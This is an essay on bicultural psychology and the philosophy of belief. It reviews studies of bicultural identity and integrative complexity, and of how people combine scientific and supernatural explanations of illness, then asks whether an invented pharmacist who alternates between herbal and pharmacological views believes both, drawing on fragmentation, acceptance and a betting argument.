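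Benet-Martínez and Lee (2009), in *Exploring the Consequences of Biculturalism*, describe a study of 261 Chinese Americans at a Midwestern university. Participants looked at pictures and wrote ten statements about American culture, Chinese culture or natural landscapes. Two coders rated the statements on ten features, which the researchers combined into three scores. Density covered the number of words and ideas, references to time and overall complexity. Abstractness covered value judgements and ideas that went beyond the pictures. Differentiation and integration covered whether a statement took several perspectives and compared or contrasted things. Participants then rated how well the paragraph about feeling caught between two cultures described them, and the researchers classified 148 as high in BII and 113 as low.

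Participants low in BII wrote denser and more abstract descriptions of the two cultures. Their scores were close to the overall average when they described landscapes, so they weren't simply wordier people. But the evidence is much weaker for differentiation and integration, the score closest to reasoned integration. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 1.32 for people low in BII and 1.26 for people high in it, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations that was not statistically significant. People low in BII did not score significantly higher on cultures relative to landscapes either (p = 0.12), although a broader test of whether the effect of BII depended on the topic was significant. Averages so close to 1 also mean that few statements in either group made any comparison.

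The task was poorly suited to detecting reasoned integration because each participant described only one culture and had no reason to explain how American and Chinese ideas bear on each other. The study shows that people can feel torn between two cultures and still think about each in some depth, but it doesn't show that they had combined their ideas about the two.

The direction of the effect is also unclear, because participants rated their BII after writing, and recalling a few good or bad experiences is enough to change BII scores. Someone who has just written ten thoughtful statements about Chinese culture may have reminded herself of the ways it doesn't fit her American life. Thinking hard about a culture would then lower BII, but thinking hard about a mountain would not, which is the pattern the researchers found.

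It is still plausible that conflict makes people think. Huynh and colleagues connect the finding with research on people who value both individual freedom and social equality. Conflict between the two values led these people to describe each in a more complex way. A woman who has never felt a tension between obeying her parents and choosing her own career has had no reason to work out what each demands. Benet-Martínez and Lee suggest two other reasons. People low in BII may watch cultural cues more closely to avoid mistakes, or the task may put them in a bad mood, which tends to make people more critical.

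### Scoring how a text connects perspectives

For longer texts, psychologists usually score integrative complexity. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) divides it into differentiation and integration. Differentiation means seeing more than one dimension of an issue or taking more than one perspective on it. Integration means connecting them, for example through a trade-off, a synthesis or a broader idea that covers them all. Integration requires differentiation, but a text can distinguish perspectives without connecting them.

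Coders score each passage from 1 to 7. Here are three invented answers to the question "Should a man turn down a good job abroad to stay near his ageing parents?"

| Answer | Perspectives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. His parents raised him, and a decent son doesn't leave." | one | 1 |
| "Some people would say that he owes it to his parents to stay. Others would say that it's his life and he should go." | two, unconnected | 3 |
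| "It depends on how much they need him. While they are healthy, he would give up a lot and they would gain little, so he should go. Once they need daily care, his duty to them matters more than the job." | two, connected | 5 |

A score of 7 also requires a higher-order principle that organises the connections. Coders give even numbers to passages that only hint at the next level. The method depends on skilled judgement. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, coders train for up to two weeks and qualify when they reach 85% agreement with an expert, or a correlation of 0.85.

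Scores depend as much on the occasion as on the person. People score lower when they are rushed or tired, and higher in writing than in speech. When people take the test twice, their scores correlate at 0.80 or more if the topics come from the same area of life, but only at about 0.40 to 0.80 if the topics come from different areas. In the older tests, which gave people one to three minutes per answer, most scores fell between 1 and 2. So when researchers report that one group is "more complex" than another, the first group may only have mentioned other perspectives occasionally while the second ignored them. Possibly no one in either group gave an answer like the third one in the table.

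Even a score of 5 doesn't guarantee reasoned integration. *Getting the Most Out of Living Abroad* (Tadmor, Galinsky and Maddux, 2012) repeats an example from the scoring manual, in which someone says that whether people see abortion as a civil liberties issue or as murder depends on when they think the developing organism becomes a human being. This counts as integration because it connects the two perspectives. But the speaker doesn't say when that happens or reach a judgement about abortion, as reasoned integration would require.

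The score also measures the structure of what people say, not whether it is true. A man who believes that vaccines harm only children born in winter has connected two perspectives but is wrong. On some questions one side is simply right, so the best answer scores 1.

### Answering to two audiences

Tadmor and Tetlock (2006), in *Biculturalism*, argue that whether someone thinks in complex ways depends on the people she has to answer to. A migrant first notices that her old habits no longer work, because people frown at things nobody minded at home. She then begins to pay attention to differences she used to overlook. The next step depends on her accountability, which is her need to justify what she thinks and does to people who matter to her.

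If those people all share one culture, she can resolve most conflicts easily by emphasising that culture's values and playing down the other's. With a mixed audience this doesn't work, because each side has good arguments and will notice if she ignores them. Suppose a Chinese American manager has to report a senior colleague's mistake at a meeting where some people expect candour and others expect her to save his face. She must anticipate both complaints, so she might speak to him privately beforehand and let him report the mistake himself. Tadmor and Tetlock argue that people who find such solutions rewarding use them again in other cultural conflicts, until this way of thinking becomes automatic.

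People often internalise the voices of those they feel close to, so someone can feel answerable to both her grandmother and her professor while alone at her desk.

On this account, much depends on whether the two audiences ever meet. The pupil who is Mexican at home and American at school can satisfy each audience separately, and he has little reason to connect what he tells them until a parent comes to a school meeting. Tadmor and Tetlock criticize the priming experiments on similar grounds. Hong and colleagues argued that biculturals avoid conflict because only one of their cultural networks guides them at a time, but the experimenters had shown each participant cues from only one culture. Tadmor and Tetlock argue that this "artificially limited the possibility of biculturals experiencing dissonance", or discomfort at holding inconsistent ideas.

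They also suggest that people low in BII may still be becoming bicultural and working through the conflicts. This would explain why such people describe their cultures in more complex ways. This explanation fits the 2006 sample less well, because those participants had lived in the United States for more than eight years on average.

Tadmor and Tetlock define integration broadly, which makes their theory harder to apply to beliefs. Their definition includes blending two worldviews into a coherent whole, but also having a rule about when to use each one. Such a rule may be all a person needs for customs, as when she takes off her shoes at her parents' house and keeps them on at the office, but it does not settle questions of fact. If she treats a herbal remedy as effective among relatives and as useless among colleagues, she has a rule for how to act with each group but no view about whether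 the remedy works.

Tadmor and Tetlock quote a stricter standard from earlier work by Tetlock, Peterson and Lerner, which requires an integrated strategy to specify "when, why, and to what degree, one value should prevail over another". The "why" is the important addition, because a rule for pleasing two audiences need not include a reason for preferring one value.

A mixed audience does not always make people think harder. Tadmor and Tetlock expect the most complex thinking when the two cultures differ moderately. A migrant between very similar cultures can get by on her old habits, while one between very different cultures may find the conflict impossible to resolve and put off the decision, pass it to someone else or respond rigidly. They say that researchers must determine empirically how much difference counts as moderate. Until someone does, almost any result can fit the prediction.

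Tadmor, Tetlock and Peng published tests of the theory in 2009. As Tadmor and colleagues summarise them, Asian Americans who identified with both cultures expressed more integratively complex thoughts than those who identified mainly with one, both on cultural topics and on topics unrelated to culture. In a third study, participants primed with bicultural thoughts preferred a more complex style of thinking than participants primed with the outlook of someone who had assimilated into the host culture or kept apart from it. Only this last comparison was an experiment, and it measured a preference. Someone can like weighing many perspectives and still consider only one when a question comes up.

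In their 2012 research, Tadmor and colleagues studied 78 MBA students of 26 nationalities at a European business school, all of whom had lived abroad. The students wrote six short essays on topics such as a time they had failed to meet a personal objective. They later rated how similar they were to people in their home and host countries in identity, worldview and values. Students who identified strongly with both countries had written more complex essays than those who identified strongly with only one.

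But complexity was highest whenever students identified about equally with the two cultures, even if they identified with neither strongly. This is awkward for the theory, because Tadmor and Tetlock had set aside people who identify with neither culture, reasoning that they probably don't feel accountable to either group and so should feel no pressure to reconcile the two.

The sample was small, and the comparison comes from a statistical model fitted to all 78 students, so it may depend on very few who truly identified with neither country. If it holds up, people can think in complex ways without being committed to two cultures. For example, a historian of religion who belongs to no church may connect the two sides of a schism at least as well as someone drawn to both.

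### Is complexity a cause or an effect?

People who already think in complex ways may also be more likely to become bicultural. They tolerate contradictions better, so they have less need to give up one culture when they meet another. Tadmor and Tetlock take this possibility seriously, citing a 2004 study by Kosic and colleagues which suggests that migrants with a strong need for certainty tend either to assimilate or to keep to their own group. In the version of the theory Tadmor and Tetlock prefer, biculturalism and complex thinking influence each other.

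Studies that follow people over time give better evidence that experience matters. Tadmor and colleagues report that Fee, Lu and Gray compared people living abroad with a group who stayed at home, and found that those abroad gained more in integrative complexity over 12 months. A fixed difference in personality between the groups can't explain the gain, since it would have been there at the beginning. But people choose when to move abroad, and may do so when they are already open to changing their minds. A year abroad may also change how someone thinks without making them bicultural.

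The research on bicultural identity is less clear about how far the effect reaches. Before the study of BII, the same researchers had compared 100 Chinese Americans with 79 Anglo-Americans. The Chinese Americans' descriptions of culture were denser and more abstract only relative to their descriptions of landscapes, which suggests expertise about culture. They also scored slightly higher overall on differentiation and integration, at 1.36 against 1.22, but the researchers found no significant sign that this difference was confined to cultural topics, so it is compatible with a general habit.

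A company with many expatriates could test the accountability theory by randomly assigning new arrivals to report to the head office, the local office or both. Researchers could score their writing for complex thought before the posting and a year later. If accountability to a mixed audience produces complex thought, the group reporting to both offices should gain most, even though all three groups would be living in the same place.

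An employer might not want a large increase in complexity. Tadmor and Tetlock warn that in jobs dealing mainly with one culture, complex thinkers can get bogged down in insignificant details. Tetlock, Peterson and Berry (1993), in *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers*, compared MBA candidates' complexity with self-reports and observers' ratings of their personalities, and found traits to criticise as well as admire in the complex candidates.

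### Two explanations of one illness

Studies of complexity show how people write about two perspectives. Research on illness comes closer to showing whether people use two rival explanations for the same event. In *Bewitchment, Biology, or Both* (2008), Legare and Gelman studied how people explain AIDS in South Africa, where biomedical treatment and traditional healing are both widely available. According to UT Austin's *People Merge Supernatural and Scientific Beliefs When Reasoning With the Unknown* (2012), 366 people heard stories about characters with the disease and accepted or rejected several biological and supernatural explanations of how the characters had caught it.

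People of all ages accepted a biological explanation for at least one of the stories. Many children from the age of five also accepted witchcraft or another supernatural cause, as did all the adults. Science lessons had evidently not replaced the supernatural explanation, and adults were, if anything, more willing than children to accept it.

This doesn't show that everyone reasoned with both explanations at once, because a person can accept a virus as the cause of one character's illness and witchcraft as the cause of another's. In *The coexistence of natural and supernatural explanations across cultures and development*, Legare, Evans and colleagues (2012) review evidence on illness, death and the origin of species, and argue that the two kinds of explanation coexist in individual minds in several ways. The Center for Mind, Brain, and Culture defines three of these ways on its page about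 Legare's work, and they seem to correspond to the percentages UT Austin gives for the South African adults.

| Pattern | How the person uses the two explanations | Example | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-dependent | for different cases, or different aspects of one case | A virus made one man ill, and witchcraft made his neighbour ill. | 26% |
| Synthetic | together, without saying how they are related | Witchcraft and unprotected sex caused his illness. | 38% |
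| Integrative | together, as different parts of one causal account | A witch led him to an infected partner, who gave him the virus. | 57% |

The percentages add up to 121, so some adults must have given more than one kind of answer. The same person may keep the explanations apart in one story and join them in another, so the three patterns are better understood as ways of reasoning than as types of people. Researchers who tried to sort biculturals into "blended" and "alternating" types had much the same problem.

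The target-dependent pattern is closest to frame switching, because details of the case determine which explanation the person uses. She may never notice a conflict, since no single case requires her to choose.

The synthetic pattern is easy to mistake for integration. *Interdisciplinary and cross cultural perspectives on explanatory coexistence* describes it as a loose combination that people make without considering in depth how the two frameworks might interact. "Witchcraft and unprotected sex" reads like a single explanation, but the speaker might mean that either cause would have been enough, that both were necessary, or that one worked through the other. These meanings have different consequences for anyone trying to stay healthy. The answer shows two dimensions with no explicit connection between them, so it would probably score about 3 on the integrative complexity scale.

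Only the integrative pattern amounts to reasoning with both explanations at once, usually by using each to answer a different question. The Center for Humans and Nature's *How People Use Science and the Supernatural to Explain Traumatic Events* says that people often use science to explain how something happened and the supernatural to explain why. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard had made a similar argument about the Azande of central Africa, as *The coexistence problem in psychology, anthropology, and evolutionary theory* (2011) recounts. In his best-known example, a granary collapses on people sitting in its shade. The Azande knew that termites had eaten through the supports, and they invoked witchcraft to explain why it fell while those particular people were under it.

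More than half of the South African adults gave answers of the integrative kind, so ordinary people can join two explanations. They may do so with less planning than the word "integration" suggests. *Simulating Explanatory Coexistence*, which presents a computer model of the three patterns, starts from the view that people's causal beliefs are less coherent overall than researchers used to think. Someone asked about AIDS may put together an account on the spot from pieces she has never connected before. A fluent answer would then be evidence that she can join the explanations, but not that she already relied on the combined account.

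### Ideas that remain after people reject them

People in the South African study accepted both explanations, but people can also be influenced by an explanation they would reject if asked. *A Coexistence View of Conceptual Change* (Shtulman and Lombrozo, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of coexistence. Scientific theories can coexist with supernatural ones, or with intuitive theories that people formed earlier and have since explicitly abandoned.

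The best-known evidence is a 2012 experiment by Shtulman and Valcarcel, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*. They had 150 undergraduates judge as quickly as possible whether 200 statements about astronomy, evolution, mechanics and seven other areas were true or false. Some statements had the same answer on both the scientific theory and the childhood one, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others were true on one theory and false on the other, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is scientifically true although the sun appears to move. The students were slower and less accurate when the theories disagreed.

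The delay probably occurs because the old intuition still comes to mind and the student has to suppress it before answering. Some of it could come from unfamiliar statements, but that seems unlikely for the statement about the sun, which must be among the most rehearsed facts in any school. The researchers also used the same concepts in both kinds of statement.

Shtulman and Harrington found the delay again in 2016, both in younger adults and in older ones who had learned the science decades earlier. This replication shares an author with the original. A 2017 study by Barlev, Mermelstein and German is more independent and extends the method to religion. They tested Christians on statements about God, and the participants were slower and less accurate when their theology conflicted with ordinary intuitions about persons, such as that a person can't be everywhere at once.

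These delays suggest that both frameworks are active at the same moment, rather than one being on and the other off, because an inactive framework could not interfere with the other. But the student does not reason with both theories of the solar system together, either by combining them or by compromising between them. One theory determines her answer, and the other only makes her slower to give it.

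Hesitation alone doesn't show that someone holds a framework. An astronomer who hesitates for a fraction of a second over whether the sun goes round the Earth is not partly committed to that view, and she will never plan an observation based on it. Likewise, a person who has given up a worldview may find that its assumptions still come to mind first, long after she has stopped basing her conclusions on them.

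### Can conflicting ideas guide one judgement?

More than half of a sample explained one illness by both a virus and a witch, but the people who joined the two explanations had first removed the conflict between them. The virus and the witch are rival answers to the question "What made him ill?", but if every misfortune has both a means and a sender, the virus can be the means and the witch the sender. That assumption is a third construct, and it lets the other two contribute to one judgement. This reasoning need not contradict Hong and colleagues' claim that conflicting constructs can't guide a person's thinking at the same time, because the constructs no longer conflict.

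In the invented answer about the job abroad, the third construct is how much the parents need their son, which determines whether duty or freedom should prevail. The manager's third construct is the idea that letting someone confess first can protect his reputation. Neither idea belongs especially to one culture, and knowing both cultures well is not enough to produce them. A person could therefore have internalised two complete networks of ideas and still lack anything that connects them.

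This would let Hong and colleagues keep their claim if they added that conflicting constructs can't guide thought together unless something relates them. But the claim could then become impossible to test, because a defender could always say that constructs which guided a judgement together weren't really in conflict. Researchers could avoid this by establishing the conflict beforehand. They might ask people whether a virus would rule out witchcraft as the cause of an illness, and on a later day ask them to explain a particular case. If many of the people who had said yes then used both explanations without proposing any link, that would be evidence against the claim.

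How long people have to answer may explain much of the disagreement between the two literatures. A participant in a fish study gives a quick interpretation, while an MBA student writing an essay of several hundred words can set out one perspective, notice what it leaves out and go back. Suedfeld and colleagues report that complexity is higher in material people have thought about or planned. The same bicultural might therefore switch frames in the first kind of task and connect them in the second, and neither result would be better evidence of how she thinks in general.

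We can test whether someone has combined two explanations by asking about a case she hasn't considered. Could witchcraft give AIDS to a woman who had never been exposed to the virus? Would a condom protect a man whom a witch had targeted? Someone who believes that witches work through infection should say no to the first question and have a basis for answering the second. If she has only mentioned the two causes side by side, her account doesn't imply an answer to either question, and she may reply differently depending on whether a nurse or a healer asks.

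The third construct needs its own evidence, which is easy to forget once it has made two accounts fit together. A woman who says that witches lead people to infected partners has a more connected view than one who lists witchcraft and sex as separate causes. But she also makes an extra claim about what witches can do, and nothing she knows about viruses supports it.

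## Does someone who alternates between two worldviews believe both?

Many people use their two frameworks one at a time and never connect them. Imagine a pharmacist who grew up in a family of herbalists. At her mother's house, she brews a bitter leaf for anyone with a fever and expects it to help. At the pharmacy, she tells customers the leaf does nothing for a fever. She seems sincere in both places and has no theory about how the two views fit together. Does she believe the leaf works?

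The philosophy of belief suggests at least four answers. Her belief may be fragmented, so that in one part of her life she believes the leaf works and in another she believes it doesn't. She may believe the pharmacology and only accept the family's view for a purpose. She may be in between believing and not believing, or she may believe neither view and be good at simulating both. We should expect her to behave differently depending on which answer is right.

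### Fragmented belief

David Lewis writes in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. Even if the street and the railway were each angled the full 20 degrees towards the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

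In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, but Lewis didn't believe everything. He suggests that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. On this account he believed each of the three claims, because each was true according to some fragment, but he didn't believe all three together, because no single fragment contained them all. After the fragmentation ended, he thought that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

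If the pharmacist is like Lewis, she believes that the leaf works and believes that it doesn't, but she never believes that it both works and doesn't. She avoids trouble as long as she doesn't reason from both fragments at once.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues against saying that Lewis had one inconsistent set of beliefs, because he didn't act like a man who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points north at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks when he is on the train. Each habit makes sense on a consistent map, but the two maps are inconsistent with each other. Egan therefore borrows philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of a person's beliefs as an atlas from which she selects a map to steer by.

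People can also use two maps at the same time. Egan retells a case from Robert Stalnaker, another early defender of fragmentation, about a shrewd chess player who is terrible at explaining strategy. He can play expertly while giving his friends sincere but awful advice. To describe him, we have to match his beliefs to tasks as well as to places. The pharmacist might similarly stir the pot while telling a customer on the phone not to waste his money.

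Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, record this kind of detail in an "access table", which lists the information available to a person in each type of situation. They give the example of two witnesses to a crime. One confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a beardless man. The other does the reverse. The description "believes that he had a beard and believes that he didn't" fits both witnesses, although they would pick out different suspects. Similarly, saying that the pharmacist believes both views is incomplete unless we add when she relies on each one.

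A simpler description is that her belief changes whenever she walks through her mother's door. Rowbottom (2007) endorses this "shifting view" in *"In-Between Believing" and Degrees of Belief*. Elga and Rayo object that something about a person's earlier state of mind must explain why a belief comes back so quickly. Nobody has to teach the pharmacist about the leaf again each weekend. If she keeps what she learned as a memory that becomes a belief when she recalls it, we still have to say which situations make her recall it, which takes something like an access table. The two descriptions may differ on what she believes on the bus to her mother's house, but they can predict the same behaviour when she gets there.

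Norby (2014) argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments only redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Suppose a person acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. If "active" just means that the fragment's beliefs are guiding her, this only means that she acts on a belief when she acts on it. Researchers could make the claim informative by discovering which circumstances activate which beliefs, but Norby argues that these discoveries would then explain her behaviour without fragments.

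It would help if psychologists could identify fragments independently. Norby doubts that they can, because a cue may bring back one memory and leave another dormant even when both belong to the same memory system. He also argues that fragments can't be associative networks, because two ideas may be closely linked in one respect but not in another, and the links can be temporary or run in only one direction. This is a reason not to equate a fragment with one of the cultural networks in Hong and colleagues' theory. The failed priming experiments also leave us unsure which cues would bring out which beliefs.

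Elga and Rayo reply that an access table explains behaviour by revealing a pattern, provided it doesn't divide situations too finely. It should divide them finely enough to account for most of what a person is rationally disposed to do, but coarsely enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Egan agrees that triviality is a danger and calls for further constraints.

It would be reasonable to posit a separate fragment of belief only when it helps us predict behavior we haven't yet seen. Suppose we have only watched the pharmacist treat fevers, and we use the fragment to predict correctly that at her mother's house she will also put honey on burns and trust her grandmother's diagnoses. The fragment then meets this constraint. If we instead need one fragment for Tuesdays and another for a particular cousin, we are only listing what she did.

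### Believing one view and accepting the other

People often act on assumptions they don't believe. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen treated belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer can accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without feeling that he is.

Michael Bratman's *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, from the same year, has an example about planning a building project. The planner isn't sure he can afford to do all the work at once, so to be safe he accepts, for the purpose of planning, that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range. He doesn't believe they all will, because that is unlikely, so if someone offers him a bet on the actual total, he relies on what he believes instead.

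The pharmacist might likewise believe her textbooks all week. At her mother's house she accepts the premise that the leaf works because the household acts on it, and she brews the leaf and discusses the dose without expecting much. She can also use the premise when she is alone, so she isn't merely adapting to an audience. If only one of the two views is a belief, her beliefs don't conflict, which would explain how she can alternate for decades without feeling torn.

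However, people normally accept a premise for a reason, and they can set it aside when the reason no longer applies. The pharmacist may never have adopted a policy about the leaf. Perhaps she wakes with a fever one night at her mother's house, brews the leaf without thinking about it, and feels reassured after the first cup. Nobody is there to please and the household doesn't need the premise, so acceptance explains her reassurance poorly.

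It can also be hard to tell which view she believes and which she only accepts. She might be a lifelong believer in the leaf who accepts pharmacology because her job requires it. Her behaviour at home and at work would also fit the opposite case, in which she believes in pharmacology and only accepts the leaf, so we would need other evidence.

Norby uses acceptance to argue against fragmentation. In an example adapted from Stalnaker, someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold but goes along with it to keep the conversation moving, and for a few minutes he talks as though it were. If believing something only required acting on it in some circumstances, the listener would count as believing that the tooth is gold. On the traditional view that Norby contrasts with fragmentation, a belief guides people across a wide range of circumstances.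 By that standard the listener doesn't believe that the tooth is gold, but it is unclear whether the pharmacist believes either of her views.

### In between believing and not believing

Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a question like this may have no yes-or-no answer. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), he claims that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that she doesn't. He treats belief as a matter of dispositions. Someone who believes that the leaf works will tend to say so, use it when she is ill and be surprised when it fails. If she has only some of these tendencies, she may be in between believing and not believing, much as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

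In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) applies this to people who act against what they sincerely say. One of his characters, Juliet, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that the races are equally intelligent. But in her spontaneous reactions and her judgements of particular people, she treats Black people as less intelligent. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. He argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017) that fully believing something also requires a person to "walk the walk", so Juliet's arguments alone can't settle whether she believes the races are equally intelligent.

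The pharmacist has many of the dispositions of someone who believes in the leaf and many of someone who doesn't, depending on where she is. One attraction of Schwitzgebel's answer is that it doesn't require a hidden fact about what she really thinks. If we know what she would say, do and feel in every setting, we may already know all there is to know about whether she believes in it.

Rowbottom is unconvinced by Schwitzgebel's case for in-between states and argues that it doesn't rule out degrees of belief as an explanation. On that explanation, perhaps the pharmacist is just unsure about the leaf. But unsure people tend to hesitate, and Elga and Rayo point out that their witness does not. She is confident both when she picks bearded men and when she helps to draw a beardless one.

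A more serious difficulty is that "in between" is too vague to predict behaviour. It applies to Juliet, to both witnesses and to a man who half believes a rumour, although they will behave quite differently. To predict what any of them will do, we need to know which dispositions go with which circumstances. An access table lists this information.

The two approaches can therefore be combined. Elga and Rayo use Schwitzgebel's idea to decide when to call something a belief. They would ascribe a belief to a fragmented person only if her access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. On the combined view, fragmentation describes how the pharmacist's opinions are organised, and her being in between believing and not believing explains why neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to whether she believes in the leaf.

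### Believing neither and simulating both

Simulating a view means reasoning from its assumptions without believing them, usually to work out what they imply or what an adherent would say. A chess player does this when she predicts her opponent's next move, and a historian may do it for both sides of a schism. Perhaps the pharmacist has learned two vocabularies and sets of rules well enough to give the right response in either setting without relying on either view.

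Simulating a belief well may look the same as holding it while a person stays in the appropriate setting. Norby mentions pretence, imagination and acceptance as states that lead people to act in some circumstances as though something were true. So someone who talks fluently at the kitchen table and at the pharmacy counter could be simulating belief in both places.

Believing neither view becomes harder when a decision has consequences. A historian can leave the schism unresolved, but when the pharmacist's own child has a fever, she has to give him the leaf, a tablet, both or nothing. If she consistently gives him a tablet and expects it to work, she believes at least part of what she says at the pharmacy.

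She might act without making up her mind. In a guest post on a philosophy blog, Schwitzgebel considers a sceptic who responds skilfully to an oncoming carriage while suspending judgement about whether it is coming. He suggests the sceptic may be in between believing and not believing, because conscious judgement is an important part of belief but not all of it. By the same reasoning, someone who treats her family with the leaf for twenty years can't easily claim to have no belief about it. The idea that people only simulate a worldview is more plausible when they discuss two views than when they live by both.

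### Telling the answers apart

The cultural priming studies didn't distinguish these possibilities, because they mostly recorded one prompted interpretation per person. The table shows what we would expect from the pharmacist under each answer in four kinds of situation.

| Answer | Unprompted action | Surprise | Inference to other topics | When both settings are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented belief | follows the setting, even when she is alone | at failures of whichever view is guiding her | conclusions spread within one fragment but often not to the other | one view guides her, or she notices the conflict and revises |
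| Belief in one, acceptance of the other | follows the believed view once the purpose lapses | mainly at failures of the believed view | uses the accepted view only as far as the purpose requires | can say which view she believes |
| In between | a mixture that needn't follow the setting | her words and feelings may disagree | patchy | may say one thing and do another |
| Simulation of both | follows neither view, unless she has a third of her own | at neither view's failures | can derive conclusions from either on request, but doesn't rely on them | can present both and keep them apart |

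Unprompted action is most revealing in a setting that belongs to neither view, so we might look at what she packs for a holiday abroad. If she always takes tablets and never the leaf, she probably believes the pharmacology. If her choice depends on whether she packs at her mother's house or her own flat, fragmentation is more likely.

To test for surprise, suppose a cousin's fever is no lower after three cups. Someone who believed in the leaf would look for an explanation, such as old stock or a weak brew, whereas someone who only accepted it would take out the tablets she had brought. Her behavior over the next hour is better evidence than her first reaction, because an intuition she gave up long ago could still cause brief surprise.

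Inference across topics gives a sharper test. Suppose she reads at work that the leaf makes a common heart drug dangerous. Egan argues that new evidence often affects some of a person's belief fragments but not others. If so, she might warn customers about the leaf all week and then pour a cup for an uncle who takes the drug. If she believed the pharmacology everywhere and merely accepted the leaf at home, she should think of her uncle as soon as she read the warning.

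One lapse would not show that the pharmacist has two frameworks, because people with a single worldview also fail to apply what they know. Egan describes a friend who, when a power cut turned off the television, went upstairs to check email on the computer. This doesn't suggest that the friend had two theories of electricity. The pharmacist's lapses would be evidence of two frameworks only if they regularly followed the change of setting.

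Lastly, her mother might come into the pharmacy with a fever and ask for the leaf. Defenders of fragmentation can say little in advance about what the pharmacist would do. Lewis revised his beliefs after his fragments came together, and Egan suggests that a person who discovers such a conflict should drop the belief with less support. But Egan adds that philosophers have no general account of how to make these repairs. If the pharmacist instead believes one view and accepts the other, she should at least be able to tell us privately which one she believes.

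The tests could give mixed results without having failed, because a worldview covers many questions and she need not have the same attitude toward all of them. She might believe that the leaf treats fevers, merely accept the family's ideas about blood, and simulate her grandmother's views on the moon.

### What a foreseeable switch can cost

A bet makes the difference between alternating and being unsure easier to see. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a trial reporting in December finds that the leaf shortens fevers (event E), and nothing otherwise. At her mother's house (frame A), the pharmacist gives E a probability of 40%. The ticket is worth 0.40 × $100 = $40 to her, so she buys it for $38. On Monday at the pharmacy (frame B), she gives E a probability of 2%. The ticket is now worth $2 to her, so she sells it for $4.

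She expected to gain $2 from each trade, but she has paid $38, received $4, and no longer owns the ticket, so she has lost $34 whether or not E occurs. The trader needed to know her timetable but nothing about medicine. If she repeats these trades weekly for ten weeks, she will lose $340.

Someone who steadily gives E a probability of 21%, halfway between the pharmacist's 40% and 2%, values the ticket at $21, so unlike her he won't buy it for $38 or sell it for $4. A single middling degree of belief therefore can't describe her. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga represent one mind by a family of probability functions, each for a different choice situation. Such a family can include both of her probabilities.

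Her trades are also evidence about the four answers, if she makes them privately and with money she cares about. If she believed the pharmacology and only accepted the leaf at home, she would refuse to pay $38 for the ticket, as Bratman's planner drops his cautious assumption when he bets. If she simulated both views, she would have no reason to trade at either price unless she had an estimate of her own. We would expect her to make both trades if her belief is fragmented. Making both is also compatible with her being in between, but that answer doesn't rule out much.

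Learning can lead someone to make the same two trades without any fault in her reasoning. Suppose that a woman gives E a probability of 40% and knows that an early result from the trial will arrive tomorrow. She thinks that good and bad news are equally likely. Bad news would lower her probability to 2%, so good news must raise it to 78%, because the average of the two has to equal her present 40%:

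0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 78% = 40%

She buys the ticket for $38. If the news is bad, she sells it for $4 and loses $34. If the news is good, the ticket is worth $78 to her, and she can sell it for $80 and gain $42. On average she gains $4, a $2 margin on each of the two trades. The possible gain balances the possible loss, and a trader can't count on a profit unless he already knows the news.

The pharmacist has no good outcome to balance the loss. On Sunday she can foresee that she will give E a probability of 2% on Monday, although nobody will publish anything overnight. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, under which a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. The principle has exceptions. For example, a man who knows that six drinks will make him confident in his driving shouldn't be confident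 now.

On Sunday, the pharmacist can therefore treat Monday's opinion as better informed, in which case her estimate should already be close to 2%. Or she can treat it as a distortion, like the drinker's confidence, and arrange not to trade on Mondays. She currently does neither. On Monday, she faces the same choice about the 40% estimate she will return to at the weekend.

Egan uses a related test to tell fragmentation from ordinary changes of mind. If a plausible series of updates could have led from a person's earlier opinion to her later one, she may have had a single set of beliefs all along. A fall in confidence from 40% to 2% would pass this test if she had read a discouraging study, but weekly swings between 40% and 2% without any new information would fail it.

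She could reply that she remembers different evidence in each place, cousins who recovered when she is at home and failed trials when she is at work. That may well be true, but she had both sets of memories on both days, so her view didn't change because she learned something new. She does have reason to consider the cousins and the trials together, although she would still have to decide how much weight each deserves.

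The $34 loss doesn't show which probability is right, since the pharmacist could avoid it by sticking to any single probability, even a foolish one. Sticking to the wrong one can also lose money. If events like E happen 40% of the time, someone who always assigns them 2% and sells tickets for $4 will lose an average of $36 per ticket. If they happen 2% of the time, someone who always assigns them 40% and buys tickets for $38 will lose the same average amount. Both would lose slightly more per ticket than the pharmacist loses each time she buys and sells, although only her loss is certain.

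The loss also doesn't prove by itself that anyone has reasoned badly. If a husband gives E a 40% chance and his wife gives it 2%, he may spend $38 on a ticket that pays $100 if E occurs, while she sells one for $4. If E occurs, the $100 he collects cancels the $100 she owes, so the couple loses $34 either way. Neither has necessarily made a mistake, because they may have different evidence. We expect more of the pharmacist because she has access to everything that both of her frames rely on.

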